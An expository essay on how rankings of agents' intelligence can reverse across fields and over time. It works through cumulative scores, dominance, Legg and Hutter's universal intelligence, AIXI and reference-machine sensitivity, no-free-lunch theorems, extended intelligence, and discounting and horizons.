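# Comparing the Intelligence of Agents When Rankings Change Across Fields and Over Time

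## Agents, fields and cumulative scores

People compare the intelligence of pupils, of crows and apes, and of chess programs and grandmasters. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so in practice they compare scores. An examiner sets tasks, marks the results and ranks the contestants. The ranking can depend on which tasks the examiner picks and on when the counting stops. A grandmaster may beat a colleague at chess but do worse at translating a letter, and a slow starter may trail for a month and then lead for the rest of the year. As Chen (2026) complains in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, no definition of intelligence is widely accepted, so everyone who compares people with AI systems uses their own measure. Defining a few terms at least shows where two measures differ.

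### The terms

An *agent* is anything that acts and that someone can score, such as a person, an animal, a program or a team. This definition is enough for keeping score, but some writers require more. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) requires an agent to have a mind and goals, though he too counts an organisation of agents as an agent.

In a *task*, an agent responds to a situation and receives a number, the *score*, for its response. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the response is the move. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a simpler example, the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many of two tossed fifty-cent coins will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, and the score is the money won.

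A *field*, such as chess or translation, is a set of tasks scored on the same scale. Because the scale is shared, scores within a field can be added together. Adding chess points to translation points requires first deciding how many points in one are worth a point in the other.

The *cumulative score* S(A, F, t) is agent A's total score in field F from the start of measurement up to time t. The *current rate* is what A scores per unit of time at a given moment. The *horizon* is the time at which the examiner compares cumulative scores. "A is ahead of B" means that S(A, F, t) is greater than S(B, F, t), so the claim can't be checked until both F and t are specified.

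### Steady and Learner

This example has two imaginary agents, Steady and Learner, and two fields. In field 1, Steady scores 6 points every day, while Learner scores 2 on the first day, 4 on the second, 6 on the third, and so on. In field 2, Steady scores 3 points every day and Learner scores 1.

| | Steady | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Field 1, points each day | 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| Field 2, points each day | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
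| Field 1, total after day 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Field 2, total after day 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Field 1, total after day 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Field 2, total after day 10 | 30 | 10 |

After day 10, Learner leads in field 1 and Steady leads in field 2. This is a *field reversal*, in which the order of the same two agents on the same day differs between fields. In field 1, Steady leads after day 3 and Learner leads after day 10, which is a *time reversal*. The lead changes at a crossing time between those days. Learner's daily score overtakes Steady's before its total does. On day 4, Learner earns 8 points to Steady's 6 but still trails 20 to 24 overall.

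After day 3, Steady has the higher total in both fields, so Steady *dominates* Learner. One agent dominates another when it scores at least as high in every field under consideration and higher in at least one. Dominance makes agents easy to compare because we don't have to decide how much a point in one field is worth in another. But by day 10 neither agent dominates the other, and even on day 3 Steady would not dominate if we added a third field in which Learner had the higher total.

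### Performance, skill and the ability to learn

People use scores to judge at least three different things, and the Two Coins Game is simple enough to separate them. Suppose one player always guesses one head and another always guesses none. With fair coins, the first player is right half the time and the second a quarter of the time. In matches of ten tosses, the second player still wins about 13 times in 100. A player's result in one match is *performance on the occasion*. *Skill* is the player's average result over all such matches, here $5.00 for the first player and $2.50 for the second. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) similarly distinguishes the sum of scores in one run of a test from the average over every possible run.

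If the coins are instead loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 percent of the time and one head only 18 percent. A player who keeps count will notice and switch to guessing two, while the player with the fixed rule will go on guessing one. These players differ in their *ability to acquire skills*, which no score from the fair-coin game would have shown.

Test conditions, like luck, can make an agent's score a poor measure of its skill. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its scores reflect how few moves an agent needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and passes its moves back.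 That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a gap in the same direction with a newer model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another that preserved its reasoning.

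The headline of Constantin's (2026) news report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, whereas OpenAI thought that in its own case the first harness had hidden what the model could do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies an old distinction from cognitive science to machines: a failure may reflect a real lack of capacity or something superficial about the test. The terms above suggest that the A in S(A, F, t) needs to be specified as carefully as the F and the t. A model with its memory intact and the same model without it are two agents with separate scores, and the score that matters is the one for the agent somebody plans to use.

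Animals show the same gap between what they know and how they score. The 2022 review *Slow or sudden* describes mice that learned to respond to one tone for water and to hold back at another. Early in training, they told the tones apart better in occasional trials where no reward was available than in the ordinary rewarded ones, so their usual scores understated what they knew. Scores can also overstate learning, because practice can raise them for an hour before they fall again by the next day. For that reason, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, researchers advocate retesting learners after hours or days of rest, and some also test them on a changed version of the task.

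Skill is a poor guide to the ability to learn, at least in the one task that Abeles, Herszage and colleagues (2023) studied in *Initial motor skill performance predicts future performance, but not learning*. They had several hundred people tap a five-key sequence with the left hand, as fast and accurately as they could, in three daily sessions and again a week later. Performance in one session accounted for between 25 and 91 percent of the variation in performance in other sessions, but at most 5 percent of the variation in how much people improved. The link with improvement may look weak partly because of noise, since an improvement is the difference between two imperfect measurements. The order of the participants also stayed fairly stable, so any differences in learning produced few time reversals. But tapping five keys is a narrow task that leaves little room for a late starter to get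 far ahead.

Chollet argues for caring most about the third thing because skill can come from built-in knowledge or extensive practice. When a person plays chess well, it is fair to infer a broader ability, because the player had to learn the game. A program may play well because its engineers wrote in rules, or because it practised more than any human could. He therefore proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and get similar practice. The more intelligent system is the one that ends up with more skill over a range of tasks not known in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 games apply this idea by counting the moves an agent makes when it first encounters a game.

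Not everyone accepts the proposal as a definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle. Both objections seem right, but neither affects the narrower point that a high score alone doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

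That point applies to Steady and Learner as well. The table doesn't establish that Learner is the better learner, even in field 1, where Learner improves and Steady does not. The table starts on day 1, and Steady may have learned field 1 long before then, in half the time Learner is taking, and reached a ceiling. In field 2, Learner shows no sign of learning.

### "A wide range of environments"

Legg and Hutter collected what psychologists had said about intelligence and looked for what it had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is the best-known definition in AI research. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, from a game of tic-tac-toe to a large, complicated world.

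The definition is informal, so "achieve goals" has to be turned into a number before anyone can measure it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its success up to a given time is therefore a cumulative score, the sum of its rewards so far. Because the definition also requires success across "a wide range" of environments, a single measure has to combine the agent's totals from each one. Legg and Hutter's later formal measure is a weighted sum of these totals. Chollet notes that a median or a minimum could replace the average in his own measure. An examiner who judged agents by their worst field would sometimes rank them differently from one who added their scores.

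Legg and Hutter anticipated that the ranking of two agents can reverse over time. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. Their totals are about 90 and 36 after 100 steps, and about 900 and 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter write that the better agent depends on how one values early reward relative to later reward.

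*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an earlier example, which shows that even "the long run" can be ambiguous. One agent always acts at random and averages half a point per step. Its rival earns nothing for 100 steps, earns one point per step until step 5,000, and then acts at random too. Legg and Hutter call the two equally successful in the long run. Their expected scores per step are equal after step 5,000, but the rival's expected total stays about 2,400 points higher.

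The same paper notes that an intelligent agent may not be the best one in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn. So on this definition we should expect field reversals whenever a broad agent is compared with a specialist, and time reversals whenever a learner is compared with an agent that already knows the job.

### No fact, or an unfinished question?

One reply to the question of whether Steady or Learner is more intelligent is that the question is incomplete. "Is Lisbon farther than Rome?" has no answer without a starting point, but this doesn't mean distances are unreal. Similarly, once the field and the horizon are specified, there is a definite answer to which agent in the table is ahead.

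The philosophical paper *Extended Intelligence* (2022) largely takes this approach. It treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context, never of an agent alone. It acknowledges that if every small change of context yields a new bearer of the property, then "intelligent" applies only to one exact set-up and comparisons don't carry over from one case to the next. It therefore holds some features of the context fixed and lets others vary. For Steady and Learner, one might fix the field and the ten-day horizon and let the tasks change from day to day. One could then still call one of them "more intelligent in field 1 over ten days", but it is not obvious that one could call it "more intelligent" without qualification.

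The other reply is that someone who asks which agent is more intelligent overall means all the fields together, so an answer about field 1 changes the subject. Answering the original question requires a rule for combining fields and times, and the table contains no such rule. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, on whom Chen relies, held that an exact definition of a vague everyday term can be more or less satisfactory but never simply right or wrong. He also found that people had been using "probability" for two separate concepts, and that much of the dispute over it came from confusing them. "Intelligence" may also cover separate concepts. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and people's answers depend on whether they are thinking of what the child can do now or how fast the child learns.

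Chen still hopes for a single definition that gives "more intelligent" the same meaning for two people as for two machines. Whether this is possible when rankings reverse depends on the rules for combining scores. If one rule is better justified than the others, the question of whether Steady or Learner is more intelligent was only underspecified, and adding that rule makes it precise. If several rules are equally defensible and rank the two agents in opposite orders, there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall, and collecting more days of scores would not change that.

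## Why a lead in one field need not hold in another

After day 10, Learner leads Steady in field 1 and trails in field 2. If the set of fields is wide enough, no agent can lead its rivals in every field, however good it is and whatever numbers the table contains. Whenever one agent outscores another in some field, it trails that agent in a different field, and the proof shows how to build that field.

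### A field for every agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for agents and environments that interact in turns. An agent here is a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. Every *computable* environment counts as a field, meaning every environment whose responses, or their probabilities, a program could in principle work out.

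A policy is *Pareto optimal* within a set of environments if no other policy dominates it there. Every policy is Pareto optimal in any set that includes all the computable environments (Theorem 18 of the paper). This is true even of a policy that repeats one action forever or does nothing.

Suppose two agents, Steady and Learner, play the Two Coins Game, where a correct guess wins a dollar. Both guess one head on the first three tosses, and two heads come up every time. On toss four, Steady guesses one again, while Learner has noticed the pattern and guesses two. Suppose they also play a rigged version that begins with the same three tosses. In this version, a player who guesses one on toss four wins a dollar on that toss and every later toss, whatever the later guesses are, while a player who guesses anything else never wins again. After ten tosses of the rigged game, Steady has seven dollars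 and Learner has nothing. If we swap the payoffs, Learner has seven dollars and Steady has nothing.

The same construction works for any two policies that ever score differently. There must be some history that both could produce and after which they act differently. The environment replays the observations and rewards of that history, so the two agents have the same total reward when their actions diverge. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent chose one policy's action at that point, and 0 at every step if it chose any other. A program for this environment only needs to store a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the agents are not.

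The proof's one condition is that rewards must still count after the agents part. Leike and Hutter give the reward at each step a weight, and the gap between the two scores equals the sum of the weights from the point where the agents part. If the examiner stops counting rewards after toss three, that sum is zero and Steady and Learner tie. But an agent can lead in a field only if it parts from its rival while rewards still count, so the condition holds whenever there is a lead to reverse.

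Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random by rewarding an action that one agent takes more often than the other. If Steady guesses one on toss four with probability 0.6 and Learner does so with probability 0.5, the rigged game gives Steady an expected seventy cents more. Swapping the payoffs puts Learner ahead by the same expected amount.

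The theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists, so it would still hold if an agent trailed in one bizarre game and led in all the others. Such games are quite simple, though. Leike and Hutter point out that each one needs only a finite number of internal states, so leaving out complicated environments would not remove them.

Single choices with permanent consequences also occur outside mathematics. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note only by answering yes. By round 13, any sensible player is answering yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player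 knew. Anyone who agrees needs a reason for giving results in this field little weight as evidence of intelligence.

### Averaging over all problems

Giving every field the same weight does not help. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the *no-free-lunch theorems* for search and optimisation in 1997. The theorems concern programs that look for the best solution to a problem by trying one candidate after another. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), all such programs that meet certain conditions perform exactly the same on average over all possible problems.

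A toy prediction problem shows why a lead in one field need not hold in another. An agent sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. One rule predicts that the third digit will match the second, and another predicts that it will differ. Any first two digits can be followed by either 0 or 1, so every rule is right on four of the eight possible sequences. The matching rule beats the other on 000, 011, 100 and 111 and loses to it on the remaining four, so the two rules tie overall.

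The no-free-lunch theorems give a stronger kind of reversal than Theorem 18 because the leads balance exactly under them, but that result depends on how one averages over the problems. Theorem 18 uses no average and guarantees one field in which the leader trails, though that field may be odd or rare.

The usual average is uniform, meaning it gives every possible problem the same weight. This is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. In the toy version, it makes the first two digits useless as evidence about the third. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* makes the same point about learning from examples. The proofs need something like a uniform distribution, under which the cases already seen don't change the odds for unseen cases. In such a world, a cook who had burned a hand on the same hot pan a hundred times would have no reason to expect another burn.

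Averaging uniformly over all strings also means averaging almost entirely over strings with no pattern to find, where skill can't make a difference. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. Among all binary strings of a given length, at most about one in a thousand has a program that is 11 or more digits shorter than the string.

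How much the no-free-lunch theorems matter in practice depends on which problems the world contains. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure of intelligence because it doesn't weight environments uniformly. It couldn't, since equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. They concede that some more general theorem might limit all computable agents, but they knew of none in 2007.

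Weighting some problems more than others requires an opinion about which problems matter, but the uniform average also requires an assumption, namely that experience is worthless. That assumption is harder to defend than most of the alternatives.

### Weighting fields by simplicity

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Test-makers count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

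An agent in an unknown environment faces the same kind of choice. Many hypotheses about the environment fit what it has seen so far, and it has to act on some of them. If simple environments carry more weight in the final score, agents that favour simple hypotheses will do better on average. Legg and Hutter call the resulting score *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

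| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent |
| μ | an environment |
| E | the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | the length, in binary digits (bits), of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen *reference machine* |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | the weight of environment μ |
| Σ | the instruction to add up the weighted rewards from all the environments |
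| Υ(π) | the universal intelligence of agent π |

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits, about a millionth. The weight depends on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

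Universal intelligence can rank two agents overall even when each does better in a different field. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, with a very basic learning program. The basic program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess. But chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. The basic program learns something useful in almost every environment, so it scores higher overall.

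The agent with the highest possible weighted score is *AIXI*, a theoretical construction by Hutter. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its history and weights them by simplicity. It then works out where every possible course of action would lead and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment. Theorem 18 still applies to AIXI, so it doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing, which beats it in at least one field.

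### The choice of reference machine

The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and K measures program length on that computer. Different machines give different lengths, much as a single command in one programming language may take a page of code in another. The choice of machine hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string. A fixed program called a *compiler* lets one machine run programs written for another, so switching machines changes the measured length by no more than the length of the compiler.

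The weights in universal intelligence are more sensitive, because they are powers of two. Changing the length of an environment's shortest program by ten bits changes its weight by a factor of about a thousand. Two bits can be enough to reverse the order of Steady and Learner. Suppose their two fields are the only environments, and divide all their points by the same large number to keep the totals below 1. If the fields' shortest programs are the same length, their points count equally, and after day 10 Steady has 60 + 30 = 90 and Learner has 110 + 10 = 120. On a machine where field 2 takes one bit less to describe than field 1, its points count double, and Learner still leads by 130 to 120. If field 2 takes two bits less, its points count four times as much, and Steady leads by 180 to 150.

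Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that natural choices of machine had little effect on the order of their own basic examples.

Leike and Hutter's Corollary 14 shows how low AIXI can score when AIXI stays the same and only the reference machine used for scoring changes. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. One can choose a reference machine that puts 99.9 percent of the weight on this environment. With scores running from 0 to 1, AIXI then gets at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999.

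Conversely, the right choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as one likes (Corollary 15). Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With these weights, AIXI would follow the policy unless it expected almost no reward from doing so. AIXI has the highest possible score on that machine, and the policy does almost exactly what AIXI does, so it scores almost as high.

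Corollary 13 applies the same method to AIXI. For an ordinary reference machine, there is a policy that scores close to the minimum. It is possible to build a version of AIXI whose own weights make it follow that policy, so this AIXI also scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine.

While AIXI follows the policy, its observations give it no reason to stop, because they fit the punishing environment just as well as a harmless one. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third binary digit correctly and earns one point for each success. An AIXI tied to this policy gets a third of the digits right, whereas tossing a coin would get half right.

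Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter say the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. The obvious defence is to allow only natural machines, but that requires a definition of "natural". One suggestion is to accept a machine only if there are short compilers in both directions between it and a standard machine.

This rule excludes fewer machines than one would hope. A machine's weights can hold AIXI to a policy for as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running the standard machine's programs on such a machine takes only ten extra bits. Running its programs on the standard machine requires a compiler that includes the favoured policy. A limit on compiler length would therefore catch machines rigged to favour an elaborate policy more easily than ones rigged to favour doing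 nothing. Someone also has to choose the standard machine, so the original problem returns.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, going more often to machines that the current one could simulate with a short compiler. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down, those shares would show which machines were most natural, but no stable set of shares exists.

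These corollaries describe the worst case and don't show that sensible machines produce very different rankings in practice. Most simple machines would probably rank a capable general learner above an agent that acts at random, as Legg and Hutter expected, although nobody has proved this for a well-defined class of natural machines. But in a close contest like the one between Steady and Learner, where two bits are enough to reverse the order, the ranking depends as much on the machine as on the agents.

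### Counting only the fields that matter

Another reply to Theorem 18 is to leave out the rigged games. The theorem covers all computable environments, but nobody needs an agent that is good at all of them. For a three-day job that involves only fields 1 and 2, Steady dominates, so we can rank it first without weights or a reference machine.

Deciding which environments to leave out is hard. Excluding those with permanent consequences works better than excluding complex ones, which fails because the rigged games are simple. Leike considers *recoverable* environments, in which an agent can make up for its mistakes. With a method called *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, with odds that reflect the evidence so far, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike proves that in recoverable environments, under some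 technical conditions, the expected shortfall per step of an agent using this method, measured against the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero.

Within such a set of fields, a single general learner can eventually perform about as well per step as any specialist. But it still may not dominate the specialists, because each specialist was already scoring in its own field while the learner was exploring, and the specialist can keep the points it gained.

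In practice, most people list only the fields that matter for their purpose. An agent dominates if it leads in every field on the list. Dominance becomes rarer as the list grows, because once each agent leads in some field, adding more fields can't restore it. Suppose two agents each have a 50 percent chance of leading in any given field, independently of the other fields. The chance that either one leads in every field is 50 percent for two fields, about 6 percent for five and 0.2 percent for ten. Even an agent with a 90 percent chance of leading in each field has only about a 0.5 percent chance of leading in all of fifty fields. Real scores are often correlated across fields, which makes dominance more common than these calculations suggest.

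The result also depends on how finely the fields are divided. Suppose one pupil scores 80 in algebra and 40 in geometry, and another scores 50 and 60. The first pupil leads by 120 to 110 if mathematics is a single field, but each pupil leads in one field if algebra and geometry are separate. *Extended Intelligence* notes that researchers have no settled way of counting tasks. One could call two tasks distinct when neither task's mathematical description reduces to the other's. But two theorists may describe the same task differently, and tasks that differ in practice may have identical descriptions.

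Dominance can still be useful. "Steady scores at least as high as Learner in everything this job requires" can be true and informative, and an employer may not need to know more. But the claim has to include its list of fields, and a different employer may need a different list.

### Agents in contexts

Even when the list of fields is fixed, the tools available to an agent can vary. A mathematics exam taken with a calculator tests different skills from the same exam taken without one. *Extended Intelligence* ascribes intelligence to agents in contexts, so on its account the calculator is part of what the exam scores.

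The paper's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. Without help, he takes wrong turns and doubles back, but he eventually gets there because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. With a notebook of directions, he succeeds more often. A hiker with the same illness who has lost his phone in the woods has neither a notebook nor a grid, and he can't find his way back to his car. The paper concludes that the ability to find the way belongs to the combination of Otto, his notebook and Manhattan.

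To support this conclusion, the paper compares Otto with a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb when connected properly. Removing any one of them destroys this ability, so the ability belongs to the whole arrangement. Similarly, if taking away part of Otto's surroundings takes away his ability to navigate, that part belongs to the system that navigates.

An obvious objection is that this includes too much. Otto also needs oxygen, and a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. The paper therefore leaves out whatever an agent needs for every type of task. Otto needs air for tennis and arithmetic as well as navigation, so air is only a background condition, while the notebook and the street grid are still included. The paper acknowledges that the boundary may be vague and that its tests won't settle every case.

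One could also say that intelligence belongs to Otto alone but varies with his circumstances, just as a person can be fast on skis and slow on foot. The paper grants this view some merit but maintains that the context is often part of what is intelligent. The disagreement makes little difference to ranking agents, because on either view "Otto is better at finding his way than his neighbour" is incomplete until we know who has a notebook and where they are walking.

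Context can make an extreme difference. *Extended Intelligence* gives the imaginary example of Fred, a master maker of stone hand axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces more and better tools with far less effort, and he would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test, but he would do badly on a test of the skills needed in Fred's world. Raising both of them from infancy in George's world would not reveal which of them is more intelligent in general, though it might seem fairer, because Fred's success depended partly on his family's status and his willingness to submit to years of harsh apprenticeship. Neither would necessarily help him in the year 3000.

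In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, Frosini (2008) includes the observer in the context. He treats an entity's intelligence as always relative to whoever or whatever is judging it, such as the referee program in a contest between virtual robots.

If intelligence depends on so much, it may become too specific to compare. Otto with his notebook is in a slightly different context in the morning than in the evening. *Extended Intelligence* proposes fixing some features and letting others vary, and compares this to fitting a line to data. The slope and intercept define the line, which stays the same as you move from one point on it to another. Similarly, the notebook could help define the system, while the time of day varies.

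This shows that comparison is possible, but the paper deliberately leaves open which features to fix. It allows that someone might fix all of them, in which case the worry applies in full again. The paper concludes that intelligence is "incommensurable" among agents, meaning that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context. It says that agents can be ranked on a shared set of tests under the same conditions, but it treats the whole set as one particular task, which is to get the highest total. It treats universal intelligence the same way, as the task of collecting reward across environments with one particular set of weights.

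The purpose of a comparison can often determine which features to hold constant. If Otto's family wants to know whether he can walk to the museum alone, they should test him with the same notebook, hotel and streets, but let the weather and traffic vary. They would learn a good deal from twenty supervised walks. Those walks would be weaker evidence about a trip through the old centre of Rome, where there is no street grid to help him find his way back when he misreads a page.

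## How the time of measurement changes a ranking

Even after an examiner has chosen the fields, their weights and the tools the agents may use, the ranking of two agents can depend on time. Time affects a comparison in four ways.

The *time budget* is how long an agent may spend on a single task. One chess player finds a decent move in ten seconds but nothing better in an hour, while another blunders in ten seconds but plays well with an hour. *Experience* is the practice an agent has had before the test. A taxi driver in her first week will lose to a colleague who has driven the same streets for years, but may beat him once she knows them too. The *horizon* is the time at which the examiner totals the scores. It is often combined with *discounting*, which makes later points count for less. A shop that closes next month gains little from a trainee who will be excellent next year. The *date*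 of the test matters because agents also change for reasons other than practice. Children grow up, adults age, and a company may replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

Time budget, practice, horizon and date can vary separately. Of two ten-year-olds who take a music test on the same morning, one may have had a year of piano lessons and the other five years. Once a program's makers stop training it, its amount of practice stays the same as the date changes. So "B has overtaken A" can mean that B did better with a longer time budget, after more practice, over a longer horizon or on a later date, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

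### Where the totals cross

In field 1, Steady scores 6 points every day, and Learner scores 2 on day 1, 4 on day 2 and so on. After t days, Steady has 6t points and Learner has t(t + 1).

| Day | Steady, that day | Learner, that day | Steady, total | Learner, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 42 |

Learner's current rate is higher from day 4, the totals tie on day 5, and Learner's total is higher from day 6.

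Stopping on day 5 or day 50 is somewhat arbitrary, so theorists often add up scores over an endless future and discount the later ones. A point on day 1 counts in full, a point on day 2 counts g times as much, a point on day 3 counts g² times as much, and so on, where g is between 0 and 1. Steady's discounted total is 6(1 + g + g² + …) = 6/(1 − g). Learner's is 2(1 + 2g + 3g² + …) = 2/(1 − g)², which is larger than Steady's when g is greater than 2/3. With g at 0.5, Steady leads by 12 to 8. With g at 0.9, Learner leads by 200 to 60.

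Legg and Hutter call 1/(1 − g) the *effective horizon*, roughly how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. At g = 2/3 it is three days, and the two agents score the same on day 3. Discounting still requires choosing a horizon, because choosing how patient to be sets one.

The ranking of Legg and Hutter's two agents also depends on when they are measured. One agent earns 0.9 at every step, while the other explores for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 at every step. The explorer's total catches up at step 640. With discounting, the explorer leads only if the discount factor g is above about 0.998, which gives an effective horizon of about 600 steps.

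Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition of intelligence to depend on such a number. They argue that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They consider dividing the points from step n by n², which makes an agent look ahead about as many steps as it has already taken. Under that rule, Learner overtakes Steady on day 75 instead of day 6. They finally choose to allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment sets the relative weight of early and late reward.

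Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that limiting the total reward encourages haste. Most of the reward will typically come early, because an environment that delays a large share of it usually takes a longer program to describe. An agent that needs many steps to understand a hard environment may then have little reward left to earn, and may score no better than one acting at random.

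### What a total rewards besides ability

Suppose Steady starts work four days before Learner. On Learner's day t, Steady has 6(t + 4) points, so the two totals tie at 72 on Learner's day 8 instead of day 5. On Learner's day 6, the head start puts Steady ahead by 60 to 42 without changing either agent's ability. If both had started together, Learner would have led by 42 to 36.

Totals also favor agents that make more moves. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a very fast agent can accumulate a lot of reward even if it plays only slightly better than chance. If it gains a hundredth of a point per move and makes a thousand moves a minute, it earns 10 points a minute. A careful agent that makes five moves a minute and gains one point on each earns 5. An agent that is absent for a week because of illness or a server outage also misses the points it could have earned in that time.

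Dividing each total by the number of days the agent has worked removes the head start. Steady's average is 6 whenever it began, and Learner's average after t days is t + 1, so Learner catches up on its fifth day. But an agent can game its average by choosing when to stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an agent that moves at random until its average is positive and then stops. If every move wins or loses one point with equal odds, and the agent has time for as many moves as it needs, its expected average is about 0.57, compared with 0 for an agent that keeps playing. They propose counting fewer of an agent's moves the longer it sits idle. If it makes ten moves in the first five minutes of a ten-minute test and then rests, the examiner averages only the first five moves.

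An employer hiring for tomorrow needs to know the current rate, which ignores past performance. But a single day's score is noisy, and the ranking still depends on the day measured. Steady has the higher rate on days 1 and 2, and Learner has it from day 4.

One could also compare how fast the totals grow. In the long run, doubling the time doubles Steady's total and roughly quadruples Learner's, and neither a head start nor a bad month changes this. But this method would also rank Learner above an agent that scores a million points every day, even though Learner would need more than 2,700 years to catch up. It would rank an agent scoring 6 points a day equal to one scoring 600. And a finite record can't establish long-run growth, because Learner might stop improving on day 11.

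In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) base a measure of intelligence on the growth of an opponent's computing time rather than the growth of the agent's score. In each round of their game, a *predictor* and an *evader* simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to differ. The predictor beats an evader if it matches every choice from some round onwards.

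Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposed arranging environments into sets of increasing difficulty and scoring an agent by the hardest set it can pass. In the prediction game, an evader counts as harder when its computing time may grow faster as the game gets longer. Alexander and Hibbard try several ways of measuring that growth, some of which sort predictors into overlapping classes instead of giving each one a single number.

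This measure has no time reversals because it ignores any finite number of early mistakes. A predictor that needs ten rounds to learn an opponent gets the same credit as one that needs ten billion. The drawback is that the measure can't be used in practice. Alexander and Hibbard prove that, for Hibbard's original version, no program can always tell which of two predictors ranks higher.

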